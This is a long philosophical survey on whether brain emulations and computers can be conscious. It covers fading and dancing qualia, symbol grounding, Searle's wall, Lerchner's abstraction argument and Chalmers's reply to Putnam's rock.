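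Chalmers considers people with blindness denial, who insist they can see although they are blind. He says their reasoning is impaired, whereas Joe's mind works as well as anyone's because his functional organization hasn't changed. According to Mogensen, Block objects that this begs the question by assuming that only functional organization determines whether introspection is working properly. Mogensen agrees but still finds Joe's case bizarre, and he wouldn't be surprised if someone repaired the argument.

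### A change of experience and an experience of change

Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998) argue in *Let's Dance!* that the dancing qualia argument relies on an equivocation between a change of experience and an experience of change. They imagine a man called Bob looking at an apple. With his original visual cortex connected he is "CarboBob" and sees red, and with the silicon one he is "SiliBob" and sees blue. When someone switches him to the silicon cortex, SiliBob's experience differs from the one CarboBob was having, but it doesn't follow that either of them experiences a change.

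To notice a change, SiliBob would have to compare the blue apple with a memory of how it looked before. Remembering a colour probably reuses some of the mechanisms that are active when we see it, and in SiliBob those mechanisms are silicon. He would therefore see the apple as blue and remember it as having been blue. Van Heuveln and his colleagues add a case in which each flip creates a complete new brain of the other material and destroys the old one. Nobody would expect the new brain to notice that its predecessor saw a different colour.

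Van Heuveln and colleagues say their objection holds whether or not Bob is one person throughout. Either way, SiliBob is wrong about how the apple looked a second ago. But a false memory is much less strange than being wrong about a colour you are looking at now, so the objection weakens the argument. The objection doesn't apply to Joe, whose mistake is about his present experience.

### Mogensen's vague middle

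Critics of the fading argument can also dispute the choice between a sudden stop and a gradual fade. Mogensen discusses a recent attempt by Sebastián and Martínez to defend the sudden stop. They suppose that the vividness of experience, H, obeys

dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵

where L corresponds to the number of active neurons. When L falls below −1/4, the equation no longer has a stable state with vivid experience, and H drops to zero. One neuron could then be enough to tip someone from vivid experience to none. Mogensen objects that they offer no reason to think vividness behaves like this, and that H still passes through all the values in between as it falls.

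His own proposal is that Joe's experience neither stops suddenly nor fades. He grants, for the sake of argument, that no rational person could be as wrong as Joe would have to be, and reasons as follows:

1. Suppose that experience is a kind of brain activity and so requires neural tissue, just as water has to be made of H₂O. The experience of the basketball game is one pattern of activity across the whole brain.
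2. As surgeons replace the neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less clear that it is a pattern of *brain* activity.
3. There is no sharp line between brain activity and other activity. In the middle of the series, it is therefore indeterminate whether Joe has the original experience.
4. No other pattern of the right kind ever replaces the original one, so Joe definitely has no other experience, such as a dimmer one.
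5. So Joe starts out definitely having the full experience, passes through stages where it is indeterminate whether he has any, and ends up definitely having none.

Mogensen compares this to replacing the bronze in a statue of Aristotle with gold, bit by bit. At some point it is indeterminate whether there is still a bronze statue of Aristotle, but there is never a bronze statue of anyone else. Similarly, nobody in the series is definitely both conscious and wrong about what their experience is like. There is also no neuron whose replacement definitely ended the experience.

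Some philosophers think that vague words have sharp boundaries that we can't discover. On their view, replacing some particular neuron ends Joe's experience. Mogensen says this needn't be mysterious. If you write "her socks are bright yellow" again and again, pressing more lightly each time, the writing gets fainter but the socks it describes don't get any duller. Eventually there is no sentence at all. Joe's experience could likewise represent bright uniforms until it ends, while the brain activity that carries it degrades. We know our experiences mainly through what they represent, so Joe would have no change to notice.

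The proposal faces a difficulty if surgeons replace all the visual neurons first, because it seems Joe would then lose his sight but keep his headache, and he would be wrong when he said he could see. To avoid this, Mogensen assumes holism, the view that a part of the pattern is conscious only because it belongs to a conscious whole. The neurons behind the headache then can't produce it by themselves. Chalmers accepts a form of holism, with some caveats, which makes it awkward for him to object. Victor Lamme holds that local activity at the back of the brain is enough for visual experience, which counts against holism. But such activity might never reach introspection, which would be a problem for premise 5.

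In an earlier version of the paper, Mogensen (2024) wrote that he had "certainly not refuted" the argument and that he went back and forth on whether to believe in holism. Many philosophers, including Chalmers, also doubt that there are borderline cases of consciousness. It is hard to imagine a pain that is neither definitely there nor definitely absent. Mogensen answers that humans evolved gradually from single cells, so it is not believable that consciousness began at a precise moment. His proposal shows how someone who already believes that experience requires neurons could avoid the conclusion that Joe is badly wrong about his experience, but it gives no reason to hold that belief.

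### From a brain of chips to a program

Someone could accept the fading argument's conclusion that Robot feels pain and still doubt that an emulation on an ordinary computer does, because the two are built differently. Robot has a separate physical part for each neuron, whereas the emulation of the woman with the pinched hand has numbers in memory that stand for her neurons and a few processors that update them.

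Chalmers tries to close this gap by extending the series. Surgeons replace the neurons with tiny agents instead of chips, and each agent does one neuron's job. One agent then takes over another's job, keeping written records of both neurons' states, and this continues until a single agent does every job. Chalmers also uses this step in *The Conscious Mind*. Any pain would belong to the whole system, as in the systems reply to Searle, and not to the last agent, which only helps the records affect one another. In a computer, the processor takes the agent's place and the records are in memory.

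The extension depends on the claim that doubling up preserves the brain's functional organization. Suppose neuron A makes neuron B fire. The single agent reads on A's record that A is firing, follows a rule, and writes "firing" on B's record. If A had been recorded as silent, the agent would have left B silent, so B still depends on A as it did in the brain. The agent also has to keep the old records until it has updated every neuron, or it would base some updates on a mixture of old and new states. If it does, the system seems to meet Chalmers's definition of functional organization, which involves only parts, their states and how those states depend on one another.

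But doubling up also changes how the parts act on one another. In Robot, A's chip acts on B's chip, and billions of chips work at once. With one agent, the records do nothing until the agent gets to them, and every influence passes through that agent. Someone who thinks experience depends on how physical parts interact can accept the chips and reject the single agent. Integrated information theory, for instance, denies that having the right function is enough for consciousness.

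Chalmers could ask this critic about a patient halfway through the doubling up, who would report vivid experience while hers was fading. However, the same reasoning could support the claim that Block's giant lookup table is conscious. Suppose surgeons replace a small group of neurons with a table that lists the right output for every possible history of inputs, then do the same for larger and larger groups until one table covers the whole brain. The patient behaves normally throughout. If the oddness of unnoticed fading were enough to show that experience never fades, the final table would be conscious.

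Chalmers can avoid this result by saying that the tables destroy the brain's fine-grained organization, so the patient's mind no longer works as it did. But the critic can say the same about doubling up.

| System | Separate state for each neuron | Separate working part for each neuron | Same answers as the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain of chips | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One agent per neuron | Yes | Yes | Yes |
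| One agent with records | Yes | No | Yes, though perhaps very slowly |
| Giant lookup table | No | No | Yes |

The single agent keeps more of the brain's organization than the table does, because it stores a state for every neuron and updates each one based on the others. If that is the organization that matters, the argument extends to programs, but the replacement story doesn't show that it is. Replacing neurons with chips is persuasive because every part and connection stays in place, which isn't true of doubling up.

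### Believing in both zombies and organizational invariance

Chalmers argues that zombies are possible, but he also argues for organizational invariance, the principle that any system with the same functional organization as a conscious person is also conscious. Sebastián accepts that these claims don't directly contradict each other, because the principle is only meant to hold under our laws of nature. He thinks they do conflict for people who respond to the zombie argument with a kind of panpsychism. On this form of Russellian monism, the hidden nature of the basic particles gives rise to experience when the particles combine in the right way.

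Suppose surgeons replace the woman's neurons with other parts that do the same job. If her experience disappears or changes, organizational invariance is false. If it stays the same however differently the new parts are built, the hidden nature of her particles doesn't seem to determine what she experiences. The panpsychist might say that this nature determines only whether she has any experience. But then we could conceive of a world with the same physics and the same hidden natures as ours, where people have different experiences. The zombie argument's reasoning would apply again, to the kind of experience people have.

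In his other argument, Sebastián imagines a world that no physical test could distinguish from ours, in which only some particles can give rise to experience. Marta lives there and has a terrible headache. Surgeons give her a copy of her pain circuit, made of particles that can't support experience, and a switch between the two circuits. Each time they flip it, her pain disappears or returns, but she never notices a difference. According to Sebastián, panpsychists have to take this world seriously, and all our physical evidence would be the same if we lived in it. He concludes that panpsychists have no reason to believe that qualia don't fade or dance in our world.

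A dualist who believes zombies are possible but also accepts organizational invariance has a fairly good answer. On this view, laws of nature attach experience directly to functional organization, and hidden natures play no part. Some possible worlds have stranger laws, but in some possible worlds the sun doesn't rise tomorrow, and we still have good evidence that it will. Sebastián anticipates this comparison and replies that we can't ignore such worlds when the debate is about the laws of nature themselves. That standard seems too strict, because it would leave us without evidence for any law.

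A Russellian monist would find it harder to hold both views. They could say that all matter in our world has the same kind of hidden nature, so silicon can support experience as well as neurons can. But they would also have to say that neurons and chips with the same functional organization support the same experience, even though they arrange that matter differently. This position is consistent, but nothing in the zombie argument supports it, so they would have to rely on the case against fading and dancing qualia.

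## Symbols that people interpret and machines that execute them

Many people who would accept a brain made of silicon chips still think an emulation is different, because it only simulates a brain. Searle wrote in 1980 that nobody expects a simulated fire to burn down the neighbourhood or a simulated rainstorm to soak anyone. Bishop and Nasuto repeat the remark with approval in *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026). By the same reasoning, it seems odd to expect a simulated brain to feel anything.

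But simulating some activities also performs them. A simulated pocket calculator really adds 17 and 25, and a simulated chess player can really beat you. Functionalists think pain is more like adding than like rain, while people who identify pain with a process in living tissue think the opposite. The storm example illustrates the second view but gives no reason to hold it.

The example also combines two objections. The first is that an emulation only describes a brain, just as a weather program is about the weather only because people read its numbers as temperatures and rainfall. If so, the emulation could no more be in pain than a neurology textbook could. The second is that something real happens inside the computer, but it lacks an ingredient that brains have, just as the weather computer lacks water. Critics who make this objection have to say what is missing and why pain depends on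 it.

### One line of code

An emulation might contain a line like this:

`V = V + dt * I / C`

Here V is the voltage across a neuron's membrane, I is the current flowing in, C is the membrane's capacitance (how much charge it takes to change the voltage by a given amount), and dt is a short step of time. If V is −70 millivolts, I is 200 picoamps, C is 100 picofarads, and dt is 0.1 milliseconds, the new V is −69.8 millivolts.

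The line does nothing when printed on paper, but once someone translates it into machine instructions and loads them into a processor, it causes the machine to replace the bits for −70 with the bits for −69.8. This happens whether or not anyone knows what V stands for. An engineer could use the same line to model a water tank, with V as the water level relative to the rim, I as the inflow and C as the area of the tank. In suitable units, −70 would mean that the water was 70 millimetres below the rim, and the processor would go through exactly the same steps.

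People say that a computer "interprets" its instructions, which is confusing because the word has at least three senses. The psychologist Stevan Harnad separates them in *Harnad responds*, a reply to the computer scientist Patrick Hayes.

| Sense of "interpret" | What happens with the line of code | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| A machine executes an instruction | The stored number changes from −70 to −69.8 | A suitable processor |
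| A person consciously follows a rule | A clerk works out −69.8 and writes it down | Somebody who understands the rule |
| A symbol has a meaning | "V" refers to a membrane voltage | Disputed |

In *Virtual Symposium on Virtual Mind* (Hayes, Harnad and colleagues, 1992), Hayes says that computers don't literally read rules and obey them. Moving an instruction into the processor puts the processor into a state that causes certain changes, and programmers speak of "following rules" only as a metaphor. Harnad agrees that this differs from what a clerk does, but he thinks neither process explains how a thought comes to be about something. A machine can execute the line and a clerk can follow it without V being about a neuron for either of them.

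### Where the meaning comes from

*Computation Is Just Interpretable Symbol Manipulation* (Harnad, 1994) defines computation as manipulating symbols by rules that depend only on the symbols' shapes. The shapes are arbitrary. The numeral "3" doesn't resemble three of anything, and replacing every "3" with a squiggle wouldn't change the computation if the same rules applied to the squiggle. Harnad would hardly call it computing if a machine could add 2 and 2 only while connected to two pairs of objects.

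Harnad also requires that people could in principle interpret the whole system in a way that makes sense throughout. A system with only two symbols, 0 and 1, meets this requirement too easily, because you can take 0 to mean "Life is like a bagel" and 1 to mean that it isn't, or the other way round. But if you swap the meanings of "true" and "false" in English and leave every other word alone, most of what people say stops making sense. Harnad suspects that this difference separates computers from things like walls, although he says someone still has to work it out formally. In his view, if a systematic interpretation exists, the system is computing, even if nobody ever finds that interpretation.

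So in Harnad's view, people don't decide whether a machine computes, but they do supply the meaning of its symbols. His argument is:

1. A computer's symbols have only the meanings that interpreters project onto them.
2. Our thoughts have meanings without anyone interpreting them.
3. So thinking is not just computation.

He calls the gap between the two the symbol grounding problem. Narrowing down the sensible readings of a set of symbols doesn't close that gap. An undeciphered inscription may have only one sensible translation, but nobody thinks the stone understands it. The same applies to an emulation, even if it contains so many values and rules that no system of water tanks would fit them all and perhaps only one sensible reading is left.

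Harnad's remedy is to connect the symbols to the world through sensors and action, so that a robot can recognize and handle the things its symbols are about. A digital camera already has a trivial kind of grounding, because its internal states depend on the light that reaches it and not just on how people interpret them. Harnad doesn't think this gives the camera beliefs, and he would require the robot to match everything people can do, in conversation and in dealing with objects.

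He also thinks that people partly consist of sensorimotor transducers, which convert one kind of signal into another, as the eye does with light. He holds that there is no thinking without transducer activity. A general-purpose computer can run almost any program, but no program can make it detect light without a light sensor.

The emulation of the woman with the pinched hand has only a simulated hand, so Harnad should say that it has no thoughts, however accurate it is. That seems too strong. The technicians copied the emulation from someone who had used her hands for decades. Its states for "hand" are as they are because real hands affected her brain, and this is true however anyone interprets them. People also think and feel while dreaming, when their senses contribute very little. Harnad could answer that his transducers include their "analog extensions" further inside the brain, which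 are still active in dreams. But then he would be objecting that the emulation lacks the right physical process, which is different from saying that its symbols have no connection to the world.

Bishop and Nasuto don't think sensors would be enough. They say a situation matters to an organism because the organism has to keep itself alive, and that hunger and pain are part of how it matters. A "tin-can robot" has nothing at stake, however many cameras it has. They also describe a robot controlled by a culture of living rat neurons, which showed no sign of understanding or agency, and conclude that brain tissue doesn't help without the rest of the organism's self-maintenance. This is weak evidence, since almost any theory would predict the same result for a dish of rat neurons driving a small robot.

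### Whether the man in the room runs the program

In the 1992 symposium, held electronically, Hayes, Harnad, the computer scientist Donald Perlis and Ned Block argued about Searle's Chinese Room, particularly the version in which the man memorizes the rules. They asked whether a mind could be virtual and still be real. Programmers call a system "virtual" if it exists as a higher level of activity in another system, like the games console imitated on a laptop.

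Perlis thought it could, and defended the idea that the man's head might contain a second thinker he is unaware of. He objected that computationalists claim exactly that minds arise at a higher level in this way, and that Searle offers no argument against it beyond finding it unbelievable. Perlis didn't claim to have shown that such a mind exists.

Harnad replied that the thought experiment gives us a way to check from the inside whether a computer understands Chinese, which is normally impossible. Because anything that runs the program is supposed to understand Chinese, Searle can run it himself and report that he doesn't. Harnad compared this to a periscope that lets us see past a barrier. He added that if anything people can interpret as a mind counts as one, we may as well stop distinguishing real fires from simulated ones.

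But the periscope only shows what it is like to be the man, and Perlis had already said that the man wouldn't notice the second mind. The comparison with fires assumes that a simulated mind isn't a real mind, which was the point in dispute.

Hayes rejected Searle's argument for a different reason. He thought the man in the room isn't running the program at all, only simulating a computer, like a programmer who looks for a mistake by working through the code with pencil and paper. The man can get bored and take a nap, which a computer can't. For Hayes, a real implementation needs a mechanism in which the program causes the right changes. An abacus doesn't qualify, because nothing moves the beads unless you add a motor and some way of sensing where they are.

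Hayes allows that Searle might absorb the rules so thoroughly that they ran by themselves. In that case, whenever anyone spoke to him in Chinese, Searle would fall into something like a coma while another mind took over his ears and voice. Hayes suggests testing this by asking Searle in English how it's going while he is preparing an answer in Chinese. If Searle asks for quiet because he is trying to keep track of the rules, the program isn't running.

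Harnad thought this was special pleading. The man goes through the same code as the computer and gives the same answers, and computationalists had always said that it doesn't matter what carries out the steps. He conceded that if Hayes could find a criterion for implementation that wasn't arbitrary, people would have to reconsider the Chinese Room. Block disagreed with Hayes too and saw no reason why an implementation that involves a mind shouldn't be a real one.

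Block seems to be right about this. The man's ability to stop can't disqualify him, since an operating system can suspend a program and a power cut can end it. While a conscientious clerk keeps working, each state leads to the next as the rules require. A functionalist might still like Hayes's view, because it would mean that a clerk working through the book of a brain needn't cause any pain, while an emulation on a computer could. But they would have to explain why a system can't have a mind of its own if one of its parts has a mind. Block meant his example of the body made of tiny inhabited spaceships to show that it can.

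An ordinary processor has no mind and can't decide to stop, so Hayes and Block would count an emulation running on one as a real implementation. Harnad would agree that the emulation was running but would still say its symbols meant nothing.

### Searle's wall

The Chinese Room takes for granted that the man runs a program. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), Searle went further and argued that whether anything runs a program depends on an observer, because "syntax is not intrinsic to physics". Physics describes masses and charges, but doesn't describe anything as a symbol. He said that the wall behind him contained so many moving molecules that some pattern in their movements would match the structure of WordStar, a word processor popular in the 1980s, and that a big enough wall would match any program, including whatever program the brain is supposed to run.

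If Searle is right, "this computer is running an emulation of her brain" is like "this piece of paper is worth ten dollars". Each can be true, but only because of how people treat the object. It would then be very strange if her pain depended on whether the computer was running the emulation.

Hayes thinks that Searle's wall example makes the same mistake as the abacus example, because nothing in the wall makes the program happen. You can make a letter k appear in your document by pressing a key on a computer, but not by doing anything to the wall. Harnad thinks a wall performs only a trivial computation. Putnam had proved a theorem with implications similar to Searle's example in 1988, and Chalmers answered it by considering what a system would have done with other inputs. Searle himself accepted that a stricter definition, which required the right causal relations among a program's states,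 could rule out walls. But he thought this would not solve the deeper problem, since it would still be up to us to treat some of the states as symbols.

So his argument depends on the claim that nothing is a symbol unless someone uses it as one, not on the wall. Even if that claim is true, a functionalist can reply that the emulation needs only states that cause one another in the right pattern, and whether it has them doesn't seem to depend on whether anyone treats them as symbols.

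### Lerchner's mapmaker

Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, tries to close off that reply. He works at Google DeepMind, though he writes for himself and not for the company. He says earlier critics mostly relied on the feeling that something is missing from a computer, whereas he examines where computation comes from. His argument is roughly:

1. The voltages in a computer vary continuously.
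2. Computation requires a finite set of symbols, such as 0 and 1.
3. Physics doesn't provide this set. Someone who already has experiences must choose it and assign physical states to it.
4. So computation depends on experience and can't be what produces it.

Lerchner calls the person who does this the "mapmaker", because "observer" sounds too passive to him. The mapmaker first forms concepts, such as red, by finding what many experiences have in common, and then assigns physical states to those concepts, a step Lerchner calls "alphabetization". He believes that physics gives rise to consciousness, consciousness to concepts, and concepts to computation. He thinks computational functionalists have the order backwards, because they believe that physics gives rise to computation and computation to consciousness.

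To support the third premise, he imagines a device that steps through a series of stable voltages. Depending on the key you use to interpret them, you could read the series as a melody, the same melody played backwards, or a stream of stock market prices. Nothing in the voltages makes one reading more correct than another. He says the same of an analog clock, which is just moving metal until someone takes the angles of its hands to mean three o'clock.

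Lerchner thinks an artificial system might be conscious without being alive, but only because of its physical constitution, not because of the program it ran. He compares an emulation to a graphics processor that simulates photosynthesis perfectly but makes no glucose.

### Whether the labels make a difference to the machine

The melody example shows that people can interpret the same voltages in different ways, but their interpretations don't change what the machine does. Suppose half of the technicians think they are running a model of the woman's brain and the other half think they are running a model of a complicated system of water tanks. The memory holds the same numbers for both groups, and those numbers change in the same way. The machine would keep running even if everyone forgot what the numbers stood for.

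Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, make this point about a single transistor. Calling a certain voltage "1" is a convention, but the label doesn't affect whether that voltage opens a gate, drives the next transistor or changes what the circuit does later. They think critics of computation confuse interpretation, which an observer supplies, with implementation, which depends on how the parts of a system affect one another. They accept that any theory that makes consciousness depend on the labels must fail, but computational functionalists can base their theory on the causal organization instead.

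Ma and Kanai also think the melody example leaves too much out. It covers only one series of voltages, which fits many descriptions. A working device would have gone through other series if someone had changed an input or altered a part, and these other series rule out many of those descriptions.

Lerchner would answer that even the causal organization contains a choice made by people. A change from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a real physical event, but it makes no difference to the computation because a mapmaker has decided that both voltages count as the same symbol. He accepts that a transistor settles into stable states by itself, and denies only that this makes the states symbols.

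This concession seems to give functionalists most of what they need. If the next transistor responds in the same way to 2.0 and 2.1 volts, then the two voltages are alike in their effects, whatever anyone has decided. Engineers designed the computer for a purpose, but it doesn't need people in order to work as it does. People also design locks, and once a lock exists, whether a slightly scratched key opens it doesn't depend on what anyone decides.

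Bishop and Nasuto defend Lerchner against theories on which computation is a feature of physical mechanisms. They argue that if two different machines run the same computation, the computation can't be identical to either machine. It must be an abstract type that both belong to, and someone has to decide which systems belong to it. They are right that the computation is an abstract type, but things can belong to a type without anyone deciding that they do, just as whales were mammals long before anyone classified them.

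In harder cases, the choice of labels affects which computation a device seems to perform. Frances Egan discusses one in *Author’s Reply to Oron Shagrir*, in which a device with two sensors moves an arm if either or both of them are stimulated. Such a device might put out a low voltage when neither sensor is active, a medium voltage when one is, and a high voltage when both are. If the arm responds to medium and high voltages, we would say the device computes "or". If we attach a stiffer arm that responds only to the high voltage, we would say it computes "and", even though the device itself hasn't changed. In *On Egan’s Conception of Computation*, Shagrir takes such cases to suggest that what a system computes may depend partly on what its states represent.

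This is a problem for anyone who says that a device always has exactly one computational description, but it doesn't help Lerchner much. The choice between "or" and "and" in this example depends on which arm is attached, which is a physical fact. Describing all three voltages also gives a fuller account that covers both. In *Against Computational Perspectivalism*, Coelho Mollo argues that theories on which computation depends partly on our explanatory perspective are either implausible or turn into theories on which it doesn't. Ma and Kanai accept that scientists have to choose which variables to study, but point out that an experiment can show they chose badly. If a scientist predicts that changing one variable will change another and it doesn't, relabelling the variables won't make the prediction correct.

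Still, a functionalist can't just say that experience depends on "the causal organization", because a computer has many, including ones at the level of electrons, logic gates and simulated neurons. If experience depends on only one of them, something other than our interests has to determine which one. Ma and Kanai think that a measure based on the system's own dynamics could do this. Lerchner hasn't shown that it couldn't, but Ma and Kanai don't claim to know which organization matters for experience.

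Another problem with Lerchner's conclusion about the order of consciousness and computation is that the concept of computation may depend on experience even if some computations don't. People needed minds to develop the concept of digestion, but animals digested food before anyone had that concept. Lerchner would reply that a computation consists partly of concepts, and that only someone with experiences can have concepts. He holds that when a program groups similar images together, the group can't amount to the concept of red without an experience of red. A functionalist who thinks that the right processing would produce both the concept and the experience will reject this premise, and Lerchner gives little argument for it.

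### What moves the voice

Lerchner also argues from causation. A logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, not because something hurts, and it would switch even if the symbols meant nothing. He calls causation by physical states "vehicle causality" and causation by meaning "content causality", and says a computer has only the first. He concludes that nothing in a computer can be real pain, because real pain must be able to cause physical effects, such as moving someone's mouth.

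But a neuron fires because the voltage across its membrane crosses a threshold, not because something hurts. If a physical explanation like this shows that pain does nothing in a computer, it also shows that pain does nothing in the woman. Lerchner can avoid this by saying that the woman's pain is a physical process in her body, so her pain moves her mouth when that process does. But a functionalist can also say that the emulation's pain is a process in the computer, and that it moves the simulated mouth. Lerchner needs a separate reason to think that one of these processes is a pain and the other isn't.

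The step from "a computation ignores meaning" to "meaning has no effects" is controversial. Harbecke and Shagrir call it the sensitivity argument in *From Computational Indeterminacy to the Causal Relevance of Mental Content*, and note that its conclusion fits badly with everyday situations. Michael Rescorla goes further in *The Causal Relevance of Content to Computation* (2012), rejecting the common picture of digital computation as formal manipulation of syntax and arguing that what a representation is about can be causally relevant to a computation.

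### From meaning to experience

Even if Searle and Harnad are right that the number −70 in the emulation isn't about anything until someone reads it, that wouldn't show that the emulation feels nothing. When the woman's hand hurts, nobody has to interpret her neurons, and it isn't obvious that the sting has to be about something in the way a sentence is. To get from "its symbols mean nothing" to "it has no experience", a critic must also assume that nothing can have experiences unless its internal states have meanings of their own.

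In the symposium, Harnad says that only beings capable of conscious understanding can understand anything, even unconsciously, which makes consciousness necessary for understanding. To infer that the emulation feels nothing because it understands nothing, he would need the reverse, that understanding is necessary for consciousness. That claim is doubtful, because a newborn baby probably feels pain without understanding much.

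Bishop and Nasuto have a similar difficulty. They think pain is part of what gives an organism's states their significance, so we would have to find out whether the emulation feels pain before we could say whether its states mean anything to it. Lerchner also puts experience before concepts. On his view, a creature could have experiences without ever forming a concept or using a symbol, so an emulation without concepts might be such a creature.

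Grounding doesn't guarantee experience either. Harnad says that a causal explanation of how a system avoids damage works just as well whether or not the system feels pain, and this applies to his robot too. If engineers gave the emulation a real hand with pressure sensors, they might settle what its word "hand" refers to, but they still wouldn't know whether pinching the hand caused pain.

Some philosophers think meaning and experience are more closely connected, and that feeling pain involves representing damage to the body. They can argue that if the emulation represents nothing, it feels nothing. But on most theories of this kind, a state represents damage because of its normal cause or its function, and neither requires anyone to interpret the state. Whether the emulation represents damage would then depend on the causes or functions of its states, not on how the technicians label them.

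Lerchner's remaining reason for doubt is that experience requires a certain physical constitution, which living bodies have and ordinary computers lack. This is the objection that the machine lacks an ingredient. It may be true, but it doesn't follow from any claim about symbols. He could hold it even if nature fixed what every computer's states stand for, and he would still need evidence about which physical processes matter for experience.

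## When a physical system counts as running a program

Functionalists can answer Searle and Lerchner by saying that the emulation's states cause one another in the right pattern, no matter who labels them. This answer helps only if most things lack the pattern. If a rock runs the same program as the woman's brain, then running that program can't explain why she is conscious and the rock is not. Putnam, who helped found functionalism, later argued in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988) that a rock does run that program.

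### Putnam's rock

Consider an automaton with two states, A and B, and no inputs. From A it goes to B, and from B it goes back to A. Putnam's method finds this automaton in a rock over four minutes:

1. No ordinary object is ever in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation from changing things around it keeps altering it slightly.
2. So the rock is in different states in each of the four minutes. Call its states in the first minute p1, those in the second p2, and so on.
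3. Let A be "p1 or p3", and let B be "p2 or p4".
4. The rock then goes through A, B, A, B, and the laws of physics take it from each state to the next.
5. So the rock runs the automaton.

The method works for any automaton without inputs. For one that cycles through states A, B and C in that order, we can define A as "p1 or p4", B as p2 and C as p3. If the woman's brain goes through a trillion states during a headache, we can divide the rock's afternoon into a trillion intervals and label each one with the matching brain state.

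Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, answers the proof without relying on the common objection that "p1 or p3" isn't a proper state. He doubts that there is an objective line between natural and unnatural states that could support this objection, and whether something has a mind should be an objective matter. Computers also group different physical states together, such as 2.0 and 2.1 volts.

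### What the rock would have done

Chalmers objects that the rock only matches one run of the automaton. A device that shows 4 when you ask for 2 + 2 might be a calculator or a card with "4" printed on it, but only the calculator would have shown 5 if you had asked for 2 + 3. He therefore defines implementation by what a system would do, including from states it never enters. A physical system implements an automaton without inputs if its physical states can be mapped onto the automaton's states so that, for every rule "P leads to Q", being in any physical state that maps to P would cause the system to enter a state that maps to Q.

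The rock fails in two ways. If a child had kicked it after the first minute, it might never have entered p2, so A doesn't reliably lead to B. And if the automaton also has states C and D, which didn't come up in this run, nothing about the rock makes C lead to D.

Chalmers then shows that adding a clock and a dial easily repairs both faults. The clock ticks through a series of states whatever happens around it, and the dial stays wherever someone sets it. When the dial is at 1, odd ticks count as A and even ticks as B. When it is at 2, odd ticks count as C and even ticks as D. A would then lead to B, and C to D, every time. He concedes that anything containing a clock and a dial implements every finite automaton that has no inputs, and he thinks most physical systems probably contain both.

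He takes this to show that such automata are too simple to describe a mind. Each state has only one possible successor, so the automaton can't respond to anything. A videotape of his life could go through the right sequence too, but it wouldn't be a thinking system.

With inputs, a rule has the form

(I, S) → (S′, O)

where input I and state S produce the next state S′ and output O. The system must now do the right thing for every pair of input and state, including pairs that never occur. Putnam accepted that a rock doesn't have the right inputs and outputs. But he argued that any system that does have them runs the automaton, whatever happens inside it, so functionalism collapses into behaviourism.

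Chalmers finds that a dial and a complete record of past inputs are enough to establish this, whereas a clock and a dial are not, because they ignore the inputs. Suppose one machine always prints 0, and another works out whether each number it receives is prime and then prints 0 either way. With a dial and a record of its inputs, the first machine meets the definition for the second, because each possible record determines which state the second machine would be in and can be labelled with that state. By the same reasoning, two people who behave alike would implement the same automaton if they each carried a dial and a video camera. Chalmers finds this counterintuitive, and he avoids it by changing the kind of automaton while keeping the definition.

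### States built from parts

The automata so far treat the state of the whole system as one item. In a combinatorial-state automaton, a state is a list of values [S₁, S₂, …, Sₙ], and the rule gives each part's next value:

Sⱼ′ = Fⱼ(S₁, …, Sₙ, I)

A physical system implements this automaton if it has a separate region for each part, and each region's states can be mapped to that part's values so that the system follows the automaton's rule. This means that, under a single mapping, whatever values the regions had and whatever inputs they received, those values and inputs would cause each region to take the value the rule requires next, and cause the system to produce the right outputs.

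A simple program has two parts, X and Y, each of which is 0 or 1. At each step, X takes Y's previous value and Y takes the opposite of X's previous value. Starting from 0, 0, the parts go through the sequence below. Suppose we divide the rock into halves and label their states to match this sequence.

| Minute | X, Y | Left half of the rock | Right half of the rock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | l1 | r1 |
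| 2 | 0, 1 | l2 | r2 |
| 3 | 1, 1 | l3 | r3 |
| 4 | 1, 0 | l4 | r4 |

X is 0 when the left half is in l1 or l2, and Y is 1 when the right half is in r2 or r3. If the left half had been in l1 while the right half was in r3, X would have been 0 and Y would have been 1, so the rule would require both to be 1 next. But l1 leads to l2, which makes X 0, and r3 leads to r4, which makes Y 0. The halves of a rock don't affect each other in the way the rule requires. Two switches with the right wiring between them would follow the rule in this case.

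Even if each of the brain's 86 billion neurons had only two possible values, the condition would cover 2 to the power of 86 billion combinations, so a rock or Searle's wall would have virtually no chance of meeting it by luck.

Chalmers admits that an absurd kind of system could still meet his definition. Each part of this system stores a copy of everything that was in all the parts a moment earlier, and we label those records. With three parts, the system triples in size at every step and is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger after 100 steps. With 86 billion parts, by the eighth step it would have grown by a factor of more than 10⁸⁰, a common estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe. Chalmers thinks a good definition should exclude such a system even though nobody will encounter one. He suggests requiring that the same kind of mechanism carry out each transition every time, but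 he doesn't develop the idea.

Chalmers's definition may also be too strict. It requires the number for each neuron to stay in one region of the machine, but computers with virtual memory move data around. The definition would therefore exclude many ordinary computers, including ones that might run an emulation. Chalmers suggests saying that the machine implements a more complicated automaton, which also tracks where the data is, and relating that automaton to the original mathematically.

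In *Combinatorial-state automata and models of computation*, Curtis Brown (2012; not the Richard Brown who imagined shombies) raises a more serious objection. He argues that finite combinatorial-state automata without inputs still have trivial implementations, much like those Chalmers wanted to exclude. Chalmers had hoped that the structure of such automata could explain why someone cut off from all sensation still has a mind. An emulation in a sealed simulated world has no outside input either. Chalmers also offers another way to treat the person who is cut off, by counting possible signals to the visual cortex as inputs. One could likewise count signals from the simulated body as inputs to the simulated brain. If Brown is right, a functionalist must either count inputs this way or adopt a stricter definition of implementation. But his objection doesn't show that an ordinary rock matches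 a brain that receives inputs.

### Olympia

Chalmers's answer makes running a program depend partly on things that never happen. Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, had already argued that experience can't depend on them in this way. He says that a computational theory of consciousness needs the first two of these claims, and that the third is very hard to deny:

- **Sufficiency:** anything that runs the right program on the right data has a certain experience while it does so.
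- **Necessity:** nothing has that experience unless it is performing some nontrivial computation.
- **Activity:** two systems with exactly the same physical activity over a period have the same experiences, if any, during it.

He then describes a machine to show that they are inconsistent. He starts with Klara, a clockwork computer whose memory is a row of water troughs, with a full trough standing for 1 and an empty one for 0. Klara is supposed to have a toothache when she runs a certain program on certain data. Maudlin doesn't think that clockwork and water are obviously the wrong materials, since he finds it no easier to understand how neurons produce a toothache.

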